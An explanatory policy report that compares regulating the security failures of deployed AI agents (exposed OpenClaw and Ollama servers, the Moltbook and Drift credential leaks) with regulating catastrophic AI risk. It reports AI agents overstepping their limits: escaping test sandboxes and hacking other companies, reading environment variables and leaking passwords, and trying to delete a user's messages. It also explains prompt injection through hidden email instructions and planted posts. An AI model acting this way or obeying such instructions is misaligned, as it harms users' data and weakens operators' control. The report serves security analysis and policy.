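# Regulating the security failures of deployed AI systems, compared with regulating catastrophic AI risk

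## What the dispute is about

Regulators of artificial intelligence face two very different sorts of harm. Today's AI products leak private data and get taken over by strangers, mostly for reasons familiar from other software, such as a server that accepts anyone who connects, a password in a public file, or an add-on that nobody checked. More capable systems might also help someone build a biological weapon, or carry out attacks that no human directs, killing many people or destroying property on an enormous scale. Leaks and takeovers have been documented, but mass death from an AI system has not. Agencies have limited staff and legislatures have limited time, and the dispute is about which sort of harm they should address first.

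In New York, a single agency faces this choice. The state's Department of Financial Services already enforces a cybersecurity regulation on the financial firms it supervises. In March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which concerns catastrophic risk from the most powerful models. A new office in the same department will write the detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the department's new authority covers AI developers outside its cybersecurity regulation. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office got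 its first full-time employee only in September 2026 and that enforcement is due to begin in January. The department's next specialist could, in principle, read developers' assessments of whether a model might help make a weapon, or check whether insurers have closed their AI assistants off from the internet.

### How an AI agent is put together

Most of the security failures in question involve agents. An agent is an AI model connected to software tools so that it can act, for example by running commands or sending email. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes the model as a very large set of numbers that can only turn input, such as text, into output. An ordinary program, which Rescorla calls the agent wrapper, surrounds the model and carries out the actions.

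Take an assistant that reads its user's mail and books meetings, a slightly larger version of Rescorla's own example. Its wrapper has a tool for reading mail, a tool for looking up when people are free and a tool for sending invitations. The user types a request to arrange the meeting that Alice proposed this morning, and the following happens:

1. The wrapper sends the request to the model, together with a list of the tools and a description of what each one does.
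2. The model returns a piece of specially formatted text that names the mail tool.
3. The wrapper recognises the format, fetches Alice's message and passes its text to the model, without notifying the user.
4. The model's next outputs name the calendar tool and then the invitation tool, and the wrapper runs each in turn.
5. The model produces an ordinary sentence, to the effect that the meeting is booked, and the wrapper shows it to the user.

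The mail service only gives authorized programs access to a mailbox, so the wrapper must also hold a credential (a password, key or token that proves its holder is allowed in). The assistant also has access to data, namely the mail, the calendar and usually some stored memory of earlier conversations.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, has the same parts, but more of them. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a classification of agents, divides it into five components. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) divides it into seven, partly because it treats memory as a separate component. Both include a gateway, the server through which users and other programs reach the agent. The gateway also checks who is calling and what they may do.

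### Where the failures enter

A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves working software open to people who should not have access to it. In the mail assistant, the obvious place for one is the gateway. Suppose the owner lets it accept connections from the whole internet and never turns on the password. The assistant still books meetings correctly, so the owner has no particular reason to check the settings, but it will also book them for anyone who finds its address. Similar security weaknesses can expose a whole service. According to the Cascade Institute's *What we can learn about AI from Moltbook*, researchers could have taken over Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, within minutes.

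Someone can steal an AI agent's credentials, or the credentials can give the agent too much access. Six cyber security agencies from five countries cover both problems in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Theft becomes easier when an organisation never changes its keys, shares one key among several AI agents or stores keys carelessly. The agencies give two examples of excessive access: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only those of the user who asked, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Both break the rule of least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the access its task requires.

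Plugins are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. (OpenClaw's are called "skills"; programs called tool servers do a similar job for other agents.) They are easy to add. Rescorla explains that a tool comes with its own description, so the wrapper adds it to the list and nobody has to adapt the model. But a plugin from a stranger may come with more access than anyone intended, and the agencies warn that a tool can also send text containing instructions back to the model.

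This last possibility exists because the user's request and the material the agent is working on reach the language model as effectively one stream of text, and the markers that separate them do not reliably keep them apart. An attacker can therefore use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that an AI system reads so that the system follows them as if its user had given them. This does not require a plugin. An email to the assistant's owner could contain a hidden instruction to forward the rest of the mailbox, and the assistant would read it while doing what its owner asked. Rescorla writes that, as of July 2026, nobody knew how to defend against this robustly.

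Some of these failures are more ordinary than others. Open gateways and stolen keys are familiar security problems that also occur in AI products, which is largely why the agencies advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security programmes. Prompt injection is a weakness of the models themselves, but familiar precautions still limit the damage. For example, a hidden instruction to forward the mailbox achieves little if the assistant's credential lets it read mail and create calendar entries but not send messages.

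### Security failure and catastrophic risk

From here on, a *security failure* means a weakness in how an AI system is built, set up or connected that lets someone read, change or control what they should not. Rescorla describes an incident in which a Meta employee's agent tried to delete all her messages. No attacker was involved, so it counts as a safety problem under the common convention, which Rescorla follows, that security problems involve someone acting with malice. The distinction is less clear in practice because giving an AI system broad access makes both kinds of problem worse.

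*Catastrophic risk* means the risk of mass death or very large loss from an AI system. Statutes are more exact. California's Senate Bill 53, which the document archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the bar at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a powerful model must contribute materially to the harm by doing one of the following:

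- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's text of the amended act, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same wording.

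That list includes cyberattacks, so subject matter alone does not separate the two terms. They differ mainly in scale. A thief who steals one company's email through a badly configured assistant has exploited a security failure, but the harm is far below the statutory threshold.

### How soon, and how well evidenced

People often describe the dispute as one between "near-term" and "long-term" risks. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, reviewed published definitions and found that authors used these terms to describe four different things: how advanced the AI is, when its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. For a regulator setting priorities, the most troublesome confusion is between how soon a harm will come and how good the evidence for it is.

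Strong evidence and near-term harm often go together, but they need not. If an attacker copies the mail assistant's credential today and uses it in two years, the weakness is well evidenced now but the harm is two years away. The reverse case came up in May 2026, when New York's Department of Financial Services wrote to the firms it supervises about frontier models, the most capable AI models. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2026), the department wrote that these models increase the power, scale and speed with which people can find and exploit software weaknesses, and that firms should prepare now for the models' possible wider release. There was solid evidence that the models could find such weaknesses. Rescorla cites a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that one Anthropic model found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. But there could be only thin evidence of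 resulting losses at the firms, because the models were not yet widely available.

Mixing up time and evidence also makes people talk past each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with survey data showing that experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on such systems arriving soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and feasible now.

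Critics of laws on catastrophic risk call the risk "speculative", and for years that was a fair description of a model evading its developer's control. But Spangler reports several cases by September 2026 of developers' agents breaking out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacking other companies. Spangler mentions no deaths and no losses anywhere near $1 billion, so the catastrophe in the statute remains a forecast, though one of the steps towards it has now happened.

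### Whom a rule can bind

Transformer's *Moltbook isn't an AI zoo. It's an unsecured AI biolab* describes a hypothetical attacker who takes over someone's OpenClaw and uses it to defraud all of that person's contacts. It asks whether the attacker, the negligent user, the AI company or all of them should be responsible. Criminal law already deals with attackers. The difficulty for regulators is that "the AI company" may be two companies with quite different powers to prevent the attack.

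Suppose a dental practice runs the mail assistant. The practice is the *operator*, the organisation or person that runs an AI system and chooses its settings. It can put a password on the gateway and limit what the assistant's credential gives access to. The *maker* is the company or project that builds and supplies the product, in this case the wrapper and its standard tools. It decides whether the gateway is open or closed by default, and whether anyone checks plugins before customers can install them. The model probably comes from a third party, a *frontier developer*, which is a company that trains the most capable models. California and New York set the threshold for frontier developers at training that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and place heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. A frontier developer can train its model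 to resist hidden instructions, with partial success, but it does not set the password on the practice's gateway.

OpenClaw illustrates the separation. Its model is either an outside service, such as Claude or GPT, or one that the user runs locally. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) reports that the design allows the model to be changed without changing the code that runs the agent. A rule for frontier developers therefore does not change OpenClaw's settings and plugins, and a rule about settings and plugins does not change the information about pathogens stored in the model. The roles can also overlap. Anthropic both trains Claude and makes Claude Code, a programming agent, and a bank that builds an assistant for its own staff is both maker and operator.

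### The main positions

Some people want regulators to start with security failures, relying mainly on current law. Dempsey (2023), a lecturer in law at Berkeley, took this view in *Addressing the Security Risks of AI*, when Elon Musk and thousands of others were calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Dempsey thought a pause highly improbable and wanted regulators to insist that companies deal with AI vulnerabilities under existing cybersecurity law.

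Others would start with catastrophic risk, arguing that today's problems may matter less in the long run than preparing for much more capable systems. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) sets out this reasoning. In practice, they usually want developers to disclose information. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* makes the case for California's law this way, arguing that governments need frontier developers to disclose what their systems can do and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

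People who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk do not always support security rules. Spangler reports that President Trump has called the worst-case scenarios a "hoax" and has also warned that too much regulation would help China.

Others want to address both kinds of risk at once. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) argues that how society handles present problems affects how vulnerable it will be to later ones, and recommends that the two camps cooperate on at least some projects. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to commentators who dismiss talk of existential risk, challenges the idea that people should have to care about only one kind of risk, but concedes that time and money are limited and someone has to decide how to divide them.

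## Services left open to the internet

Strangers can often get into an AI service without breaking in, because its settings allow them access. The resulting harm depends on which networks the service accepts connections from, whether it requires a login, and what someone can do once connected.

### How a service becomes reachable

A program that accepts connections "listens" for them at an address. If it listens on the "loopback" address, only other programs on the same computer can connect. The usual alternative is to listen on every network the computer belongs to. On a laptop at home, that mostly lets in other devices in the house, since a home router normally blocks connections from outside. On a server rented from a cloud company, which often has its own public address, the same setting can let in anyone on the internet. Owners also expose programs by accident through network settings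 outside the program itself. *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent*, from the security vendor CrowdStrike, mentions mistakes in cloud firewalls and in port forwarding, where a router passes outside connections on to one machine.

Many people run AI software in containers, which complicates this. A container is a package that keeps a program and its files apart from the rest of the computer. It has its own loopback address, so even the owner's browser cannot reach a program that listens only there. Container setups therefore tend to use the wider setting and then "publish" a port, which means passing connections from the computer into the container. OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, a page of the agent project's documentation, warns that Docker, a widely used container program, sends those connections through its own forwarding rules, so an owner who has set the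 firewall to block incoming traffic may still have an open port.

A login stops strangers who can reach a program from using it, but some AI software has none switched on. One example is Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own hardware. A stranger who reaches an Ollama server can usually generate text at the owner's expense and can sometimes delete the server's models. An agent such as OpenClaw is more valuable to an attacker, because whoever controls its gateway can use the email accounts, files and commands that its owner has connected to it.

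### Moltbook

The failure at Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, involved a key that was never meant to be secret. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, gives the site's launch date as 27 January 2026. Moltbook's founder said publicly that AI had written all of the code. A few days after the launch, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found the failure within minutes, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*.

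Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a service that hosts databases. The code that every visitor's browser downloaded contained a Supabase key. Supabase designs that kind of key to be public, and it does little more than identify which database a request is for. Row-level security protects the data through rules inside the database about which records each caller may read or change. With those rules in place, a stranger who asks for the list of agents gets an empty answer or an error. Moltbook had no such rules, so when the researchers sent a request with the public key, they got back agents' login tokens, as an administrator would have.

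The database held about 1.5 million of these tokens, each enough to take over one agent's account. It also held 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained working credentials for other companies' services, such as OpenAI keys in plain text. Wiz puts the number of exposed email addresses at 35,000, but its breakdown of more than 17,000 account owners and 29,631 people on a sign-up list adds up to more, and Wiz does not explain the difference. Far fewer people were affected than the number of tokens suggests, because those roughly 17,000 owners ran all 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each.

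Strangers could also write to the database, so anyone could have edited any post on a site that thousands of agents were reading and inserted hidden instructions for them. Wiz reasonably considers this worse than the leak. Beyond the harm a leaked address does to its owner, an altered post could have misled every agent that read it and put at risk any email or files those agents could access.

Repairs took four fixes because a rule that protects one table doesn't protect the others. Wiz first contacted Moltbook's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January and described the fault 18 minutes later. By 23:29 the maintainer had closed the tables with the tokens and the owners' details, and by 00:13 the private messages. At 00:31 the researchers found that they could still change posts, and confirmed it by editing one. A third fix, at 00:44, blocked those changes. Six minutes later they found three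 more open tables, including the sign-up list. The last fix came at 01:00, a little over three hours after Wiz's first message.

It is not known whether anyone misused the data. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently, so at least two parties had noticed it within days of the launch. Wiz deleted its copies, but someone else could have kept the tokens, and closing the database does not by itself cancel copied tokens.

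A year earlier, in January 2025, Wiz had found a similar but simpler opening at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Anyone on the internet could reach one of the company's databases without a password. It contained users' chat histories and secret keys, and DeepSeek closed off access after Wiz reported it. DeepSeek was by then one of the best-known AI developers in the world, while Moltbook was a few days old and apparently had no human programmer.

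### Counting open AI services

Wiz examined Moltbook by hand. Other researchers find out how common open services are by searching the whole internet for signs of particular programs, such as a page title or usual port number. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) searched for 15 programs for running language models or building on them. On 20 April 2025, they found 320,102 services in FOFA, an index of internet-connected machines, and 155,423 of these were running Ollama.

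That total includes services with a working login. To estimate how many were open, Hou and colleagues sampled services running most of the programs and sent them requests without logging in. Of 384 Ollama services, 309 (80%) responded. Of 381 services running Open WebUI, a chat page that people often put in front of Ollama, only 2 did. Applying each sample's rate to all the services of its kind gives roughly 133,000 that would respond without a login, less than half the total. More than nine in ten of those run Ollama. Even 133,000 may be too high, because the index lists some machines many times. A single web domain accounted for 6,206 services that ran from two IP addresses.

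SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a longer search, limited to Ollama. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys scanned for 293 days and saw 175,108 different hosts (machines identified by their addresses) in 130 countries. Of these, 36% appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the sightings. The total includes every host seen open at any point in those months, so the core matters more to an attacker who needs a machine that will stay available.

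Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) best explains what such counts include. On a single day in September 2025, Censys found Ollama on 21,100 hosts. More than half were on one of Amazon's networks, and over 70% of those seemed to offer 49 or more services each, whereas no host at the next largest provider, Hetzner, offered more than 26. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon hosts were honeypots, which are decoys that security teams set up to attract attackers. Excluding hosts with more than 45 services reduced the count to about 10,600. Censys then asked the models on each remaining host two harmless questions and got at least one answer from about 1,500 hosts.

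Most of the gap between 175,000 and 1,500 comes from differences in what was counted: all machines seen over ten months, all those seen on one day, the one-day count without likely decoys, and machines whose model replied. The results of Hou and colleagues are harder to reconcile with these figures. In their Ollama sample, 57% responded to requests to generate text, compared with about 14% of the hosts that Censys queried. Decoys may explain part of this difference, since they are designed to respond.

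Over 48% of the hosts in the 293-day scan advertised "tool calling". SentinelLABS takes this as a sign that they are connected to other software, and rates open hosts with tools as the most serious risk in its data. But a host can advertise tool calling with no tools attached, because the model only names a tool and a wrapper has to run it. That makes the figure an upper limit on how many of these hosts could act on a stranger's request, and the true number could be much lower.

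### The OpenClaw counts

Open gateways are more worrying with OpenClaw because it is an agent with tools by design. Censys saw the number of visible gateways rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in less than a week at the end of January 2026. Bitsight's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reported a higher number soon afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* then reported a count by SecurityScorecard, another security company. Within days, Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) gave a much larger number. The latest count is in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), from the security blog CyberDesserts.

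| Date in 2026 | Reported by | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Control pages, found by their titles | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Instances seen over the whole period | More than 30,000 |
| About 9 February | Infosecurity Magazine | Instances, on 28,663 IP addresses | 40,214 |
| 12 February | Constantinescu | Internet-facing instances | More than 135,000 |
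| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Instances that responded to Censys that day | 63,070 |

Some of the growth was real. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* points out that such counts normally start high and fall as owners apply fixes, but this one kept rising because so many people were installing the software. But the scans also used different methods. The January search by Censys looked for two page titles from the project's earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, so it would have missed any gateway that already displayed the new name. SecurityScorecard also matched icons, security certificates and domain records. No scan of this sort detects gateways whose owners reach them through a protected tunnel. CyberDesserts says exposure has fallen sharply since February, which is plausible, but the size of the fall is uncertain because 135,000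 and 63,070 are not directly comparable.

"Exposed" is also a loose word. Most of the gateways that Censys found in January required a token, so a stranger could see a login page but needed a credential or a software flaw to get further. Estimates of how many had such a flaw vary widely. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SecurityScorecard had flagged 12,812 instances as letting attackers run their own commands, and that 63% of deployments were exploitable. But 12,812 is 32% of the instances and 45% of the IP addresses, and SecurityScorecard's own blog post gives 35.4%. It is probably best to ignore the 63% until someone explains where it comes from.

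None of these scans measured harm. The closest evidence is SecurityScorecard's finding that 549 exposed instances "correlated with prior breach activity", which Infosecurity Magazine took as a sign that attackers were already getting into systems through OpenClaw. The correlation links a machine to an earlier breach but does not establish that the attackers used OpenClaw, and they may well not have, since it had become popular only weeks before. Scans also don't show whether the assistant behind a gateway had access to a company's email or to nothing at all. Most of these counts come from companies that sell protection against the exposures they count. That is no reason to dismiss the counts, but the headlines tend to use the largest number available.

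### Who opened the gateways

The maker is largely at fault for the exposure if OpenClaw accepts connections from every network as soon as someone installs it, while owners, as operators, are largely at fault if they changed a safe setting. Published accounts contradict each other about the default. SiliconANGLE, reporting SecurityScorecard's research, wrote that the control interface listens on all networks "out of the box", but Censys wrote that OpenClaw listens locally by default.

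According to the project's own documents, whether OpenClaw's gateway is open to other machines by default depends on how it is installed. On an ordinary computer, the gateway listens only on loopback, which other machines cannot reach, and OpenClaw's *docs* describe the web interface as intended for "local use only". In a container, the gateway listens on all networks unless the owner chooses otherwise. OpenClaw's *networking and storage* says the project's Docker setup script selects this wider setting so that a browser on the same computer can reach the gateway. However it is installed, OpenClaw now requires a login, and the gateway will not start on anything wider than loopback without one.

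Documentation can change after the event, so it matters how the software behaved in the winter, when the scans took place. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* checked the company's claims against the code of a release from early February and found the same split. The normal installation used loopback, Docker used the wider setting, and the software would not start on the wider setting without a token or password. The analysis openly favors the project, but it cites the lines of code it relies on, so anyone can check them.

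The analysis also concedes that the project tightened the login check only on 26 January, and that 78% of the instances SecurityScorecard found still carried one of the two earlier names. It concludes that all of these predate the change. That probably goes too far, because Censys dates the name Moltbot to 27 January, the day after. The 39.5% with the oldest name, Clawdbot, are more likely to have run with the weaker check.

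Who is at fault therefore differs from one gateway to another. An operator who installed OpenClaw normally and then widened the setting, or forwarded a port to it, created the misconfiguration. An operator who ran the Docker script on a rented server with a public address may never have touched the setting, and in that case much of the fault lies with the maker's choice of default. The counts do not separate these two groups. They do show that a large share of the gateways ran on rented servers, where the Docker default is most dangerous, with 45% of them at Alibaba Cloud alone.

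There is a similar disagreement about Ollama. Hou and colleagues write that it is open to the public by default, while SentinelLABS writes that it listens only on its own machine until the owner changes one setting. If SentinelLABS is right, the operator exposes Ollama, but that one change is enough to give the public access because the maker did not require a login. Sometimes the operator is not the person using the model. Censys found Ollama hosts on the networks of companies that had probably set them up for customers, who may have little control over them.

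### Closed defaults, logins and outside scans

The most dependable control is a default that keeps the service closed until somebody opens it, because it also protects owners who never look at the settings. OpenClaw's loopback default does this for ordinary installations. In January the project extended the idea to chat apps, announcing in its release notes, *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026), that the assistant would no longer accept direct messages from just anyone. Wiz likewise proposes preventing the Moltbook fault by having AI tools that create Supabase databases switch on row-level rules automatically.

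A closed default need not inconvenience the owner much. Someone who wants to use the assistant away from home can connect through an encrypted tunnel, which makes the distant gateway behave as if it were on their laptop. The OpenClaw documentation recommends this over opening a port. A closed default is harder to keep in Docker, where the software doesn't work at all unless access is widened somewhat.

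A required login is a second barrier if the first fails. In the Hou sample, the figures were 80% for Ollama and less than 1% for Open WebUI, which suggests how much a required login can help, although the two programs also differ in other ways. How the login is set up also matters. For example, OpenClaw's setup generates a token so that owners do not have to invent one, and its gateway rejects blank passwords and the sample passwords printed in the instructions.

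Logins can also have faults that only the maker can repair. OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one in OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.2. The gateway skipped its check of the caller's device if a token was present, without first verifying that the token was valid. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes another, which a malicious website could use to steal the owner's token and take over the gateway. Because the owner's own browser made the connection, listening only on loopback was not a full defence. The project had fixed this second flaw by the time it became public, but the fix protects only owners who update. The design also has a weakness, because the shared OpenClaw token gives programs that connect over the web full control of the gateway, and an owner cannot issue a more limited version of it to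 a program that needs only one function.

A scan from elsewhere on the internet finds services exposed by a forgotten forwarding rule on the router, or by a port that Docker has opened past the firewall. An owner who reads the OpenClaw settings will not see either problem, and an attacker would find them the same way the scan does. The scan has to cover more than the usual ports, since Censys found over a quarter of Ollama hosts on other ports.

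A company can scan its own addresses and fix what it finds, but an outsider has a harder time getting an exposed service on someone else's machine closed. At Moltbook, Wiz needed to reach only one maintainer, and did so by direct message. In the SentinelLABS data, 56% of the Ollama hosts were on telecom networks, which include home internet connections, and the researchers could not classify the network for nearly a fifth of all hosts. Cloud companies can switch off a customer's server, but often nobody has both the authority to act on a home computer and a way to contact its owner.

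## Leaked credentials and excessive access

A thief who already holds a working credential can still use it after the gateway is closed. A mail service usually cannot determine whether a request with a valid key came from the owner's assistant or from someone who copied the key, so it returns the mail either way. How much the thief gets depends on what the key allows and how long it keeps working.

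### How credentials work and where they leak

Agents mostly use two kinds of credential. An API key is a long string of characters that identifies a customer's program to a service, and it usually works until someone cancels it. A service issues an OAuth token when an employee clicks "allow" to let a program read their email or files. The program never receives the employee's password, and the token carries a list of permissions, such as reading mail but not sending it. A second login factor, such as a code on a phone, generally does not stop someone who steals the token, because the service requires the code only at login, not each time the program uses the token.

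Credentials leak because programs and people have to store them somewhere. Developers type keys into code and then publish the code. Programs keep keys in configuration files and sometimes copy them into logs when they record an error. Keys also appear in messages, as in the private conversations that Moltbook exposed.

Coding agents can spread keys further. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all the computer's environment variables, named settings where developers often store passwords, and leaked passwords that were still in use. This was part of a pattern, as the assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions.

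A conventional program might need one or two keys, but an agent needs one for nearly every service its owner connects, and anyone who reads its settings may get them all. McDaniel (2026) warns in *AI Insider Threat* that even when a company gives an agent a carefully limited account, the agent can also use any other key it finds in files, logs or open command-line sessions, and so gains that key's rights. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked keys and so benefits from the warning, but an operator can easily test the claim by checking which files the agent can read.

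### The keys in OpenClaw's configuration files

MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, investigated several OpenClaw incidents. In a case dated 25 January 2026, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open on the public internet. The researcher obtained credentials for various connected applications through OpenClaw's configuration file, could instruct the agent through its chat page, and gained full control of the container it ran in.

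An open gateway can expose more than the program it runs, because the keys behind it give access to accounts at other companies, even if those companies' own security is good. The tighter login check that OpenClaw's project introduced the next day did not cancel keys that someone had already copied. Owners had to cancel those themselves at each service that had issued them.

The case is weaker as evidence of harm. A researcher, not an attacker, found the hundreds of interfaces, and MITRE does not say how many of them exposed keys. In its table, MITRE rates the theft of credentials through an agent's tools as "demonstrated", a grade below "realized", which ATLAS uses for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents.

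MITRE traces the problem to a design in which a single agent can read every file, use stored credentials and send data over the network, with no internal barriers and no step that requires a person's approval. Its remedies for credential theft all concern permissions, including limiting what each of the agent's tools may do and giving an agent that works for one person no more access than that person has.

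### The Drift tokens

In August 2025, thieves made large-scale use of credentials stolen from an AI product. Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, ran an AI chat agent called Drift. Customers connected Drift to other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Each connection gave Drift an OAuth token that let it access that customer's data.

Google's security staff published a first-hand account during the investigation, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They reported that someone used Drift's tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The thief then searched the data for more credentials, including passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google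 judged that collecting these credentials was the main purpose of the theft.

A company could lose control of systems it had never connected to Drift. If an employee had pasted a cloud key into a Salesforce support case, the thief could use Drift's token to open the case and copy the key. Google advised affected companies to cancel the tokens, search their Salesforce records for such keys, and replace any they found.

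The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations". CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* is less exact about the number but makes a stronger claim, that the campaign "compromised" hundreds of customers. The figure of 700 probably counts organisations that had reason to investigate, since "potentially" leaves open how many lost data. Still, a count of organisations is more useful than a count of tokens, because one owner can have many tokens, as at Moltbook.

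Nothing in Google's account suggests that Drift's AI model misbehaved or that the thief needed to trick it. The same theft could have happened at any supplier that held tokens for hundreds of customers. This supports treating such incidents as ordinary cybersecurity, though AI products add to the problem by giving companies many new reasons to hand out tokens.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce closed the thief's original route by cancelling every active Drift token, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. This was fairly simple because the two companies could do it for every customer at once, without tracking down 700 separate administrators. Nobody can do the same for thousands of open servers on home connections. Customers still had to check for stolen data and replace any keys it contained.

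### Agents with an employee's access

The Drift tokens belonged to a product that companies had chosen to connect. Employees also create agents themselves, often inside software their employer already uses. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) cites data from the security company Nudge Security showing that, among organisations with at least one agent, the median number of agents was seven and about 44% had more than ten. More than half of these organisations had agents on two or more platforms, so their security staff had more than one set of permissions to check.

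Some platforms give each agent its own account, but often the agent uses the token or key of the employee who set it up, or a connection that a whole team shares. An agent that a sales manager builds in a customer database can then reach everything the manager can, even if its only job is to summarise new enquiries. MITRE advises limiting an agent that serves one person to that person's access, but this would not help here because the manager's access already far exceeds what the task requires.

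Borrowed access also makes a theft harder to notice. Logs show the employee's name, so an investigator may not be able to tell whether the employee, the agent or a thief with the agent's key opened a file. An OAuth grant also stays in place until somebody revokes it, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool, and an agent may keep its creator's old access when the creator moves to another job.

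Nudge's figures come from anonymised records of its customers' systems, which are better evidence than managers' estimates because managers may not know how many agents they have. But these customers pay for help in finding AI tools and connections, and they may use more AI than other companies or monitor it more closely. Nudge also has a commercial interest in making the problem look large. The median of seven excludes organisations with no agents, so it does not describe a typical company.

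In the same data, Nudge found at least one Anthropic integration in 74% of the organisations and at least one OpenAI integration in 67%. Most of these integrations were OAuth grants. A grant to read one folder counts the same as a grant to read a whole mailbox, so the percentages show how widely companies connect AI tools but are a poor measure of how much a thief could take.

### What shorter and narrower keys change

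Suppose someone copies the key of the dental practice's mail assistant, and the practice notices 30 days later. A permanent key would have worked for all 720 hours. A key that expires one hour after being issued would have worked for at most one hour, and for about half an hour on average if the thief copied it at a random moment in that hour.

Short-lived keys help only if the thief cannot get new ones. An assistant with one-hour keys has to renew them, and in many OAuth systems it does so with a longer-lived credential called a refresh token. The Drift thieves had refresh tokens too, according to The Hacker News. Twelve days passed between the first known use on 8 August and the cancellation on 20 August, and one-hour access tokens would not have shortened that period for anyone holding a refresh token. A thief who can still read the assistant's configuration file can also copy each new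 key as it arrives.

An hour may also be plenty. A program can copy a small practice's mail in much less time than that, so cutting the usable time by a factor of 720 does not cut the loss by the same factor. It helps most against thieves who sell keys, or who collect them and return later. The loss within that hour depends on what the key allows:

| What the key allows | What a thief could do with it | What the assistant can no longer do |
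|---|---|---|
| Read and send mail from every account at the practice | Read all staff mail, including letters about patients; write to patients as the practice; use emailed links to reset passwords elsewhere | Nothing |
| Read one receptionist's mail and add calendar entries | Read that mailbox, including any password-reset links; add false appointments | Send mail, or read other people's |
| Read and change one calendar | See, move or delete the appointments on it | Read mail at all, so the user has to type in the details of a proposed meeting |

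Removing the assistant's access to mail brings the largest improvement, because a mailbox is often a way into other accounts. The calendar is still worth protecting, since it shows who the practice's patients are and when they come in. The last column shows why people grant too much access. An assistant that can read everything is more convenient, and the extra access does its owner no harm until something goes wrong.

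The Drift theft shows how a narrow permission can limit a loss. On 9 August, the thief used tokens from a separate product, Drift Email, to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues call "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. The thief could reach only the accounts that someone had specifically linked to Drift, not the other mailboxes in the same company. If administrators had connected Drift with a key to the company's entire mail system, the same theft would have exposed every mailbox.

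An operator can give an assistant a credential with limited permissions only if the mail service offers one and the maker has built the assistant to work with it. Where such settings exist, operators have to use them. Google recommended that Salesforce customers set a time limit on sessions so that a stolen session would stop working sooner. Customers could have switched on this control before the theft.

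### When the agent itself uses the key

An agent may also use a key that it was never supposed to use, even if nobody has stolen the key. Companies often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks the agent can reach. In November 2026, Anthropic published tests of how its Claude models behave in sandboxes that researchers had deliberately weakened. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains that the researchers gave the models routine tasks that something outside the sandbox would help them finish.

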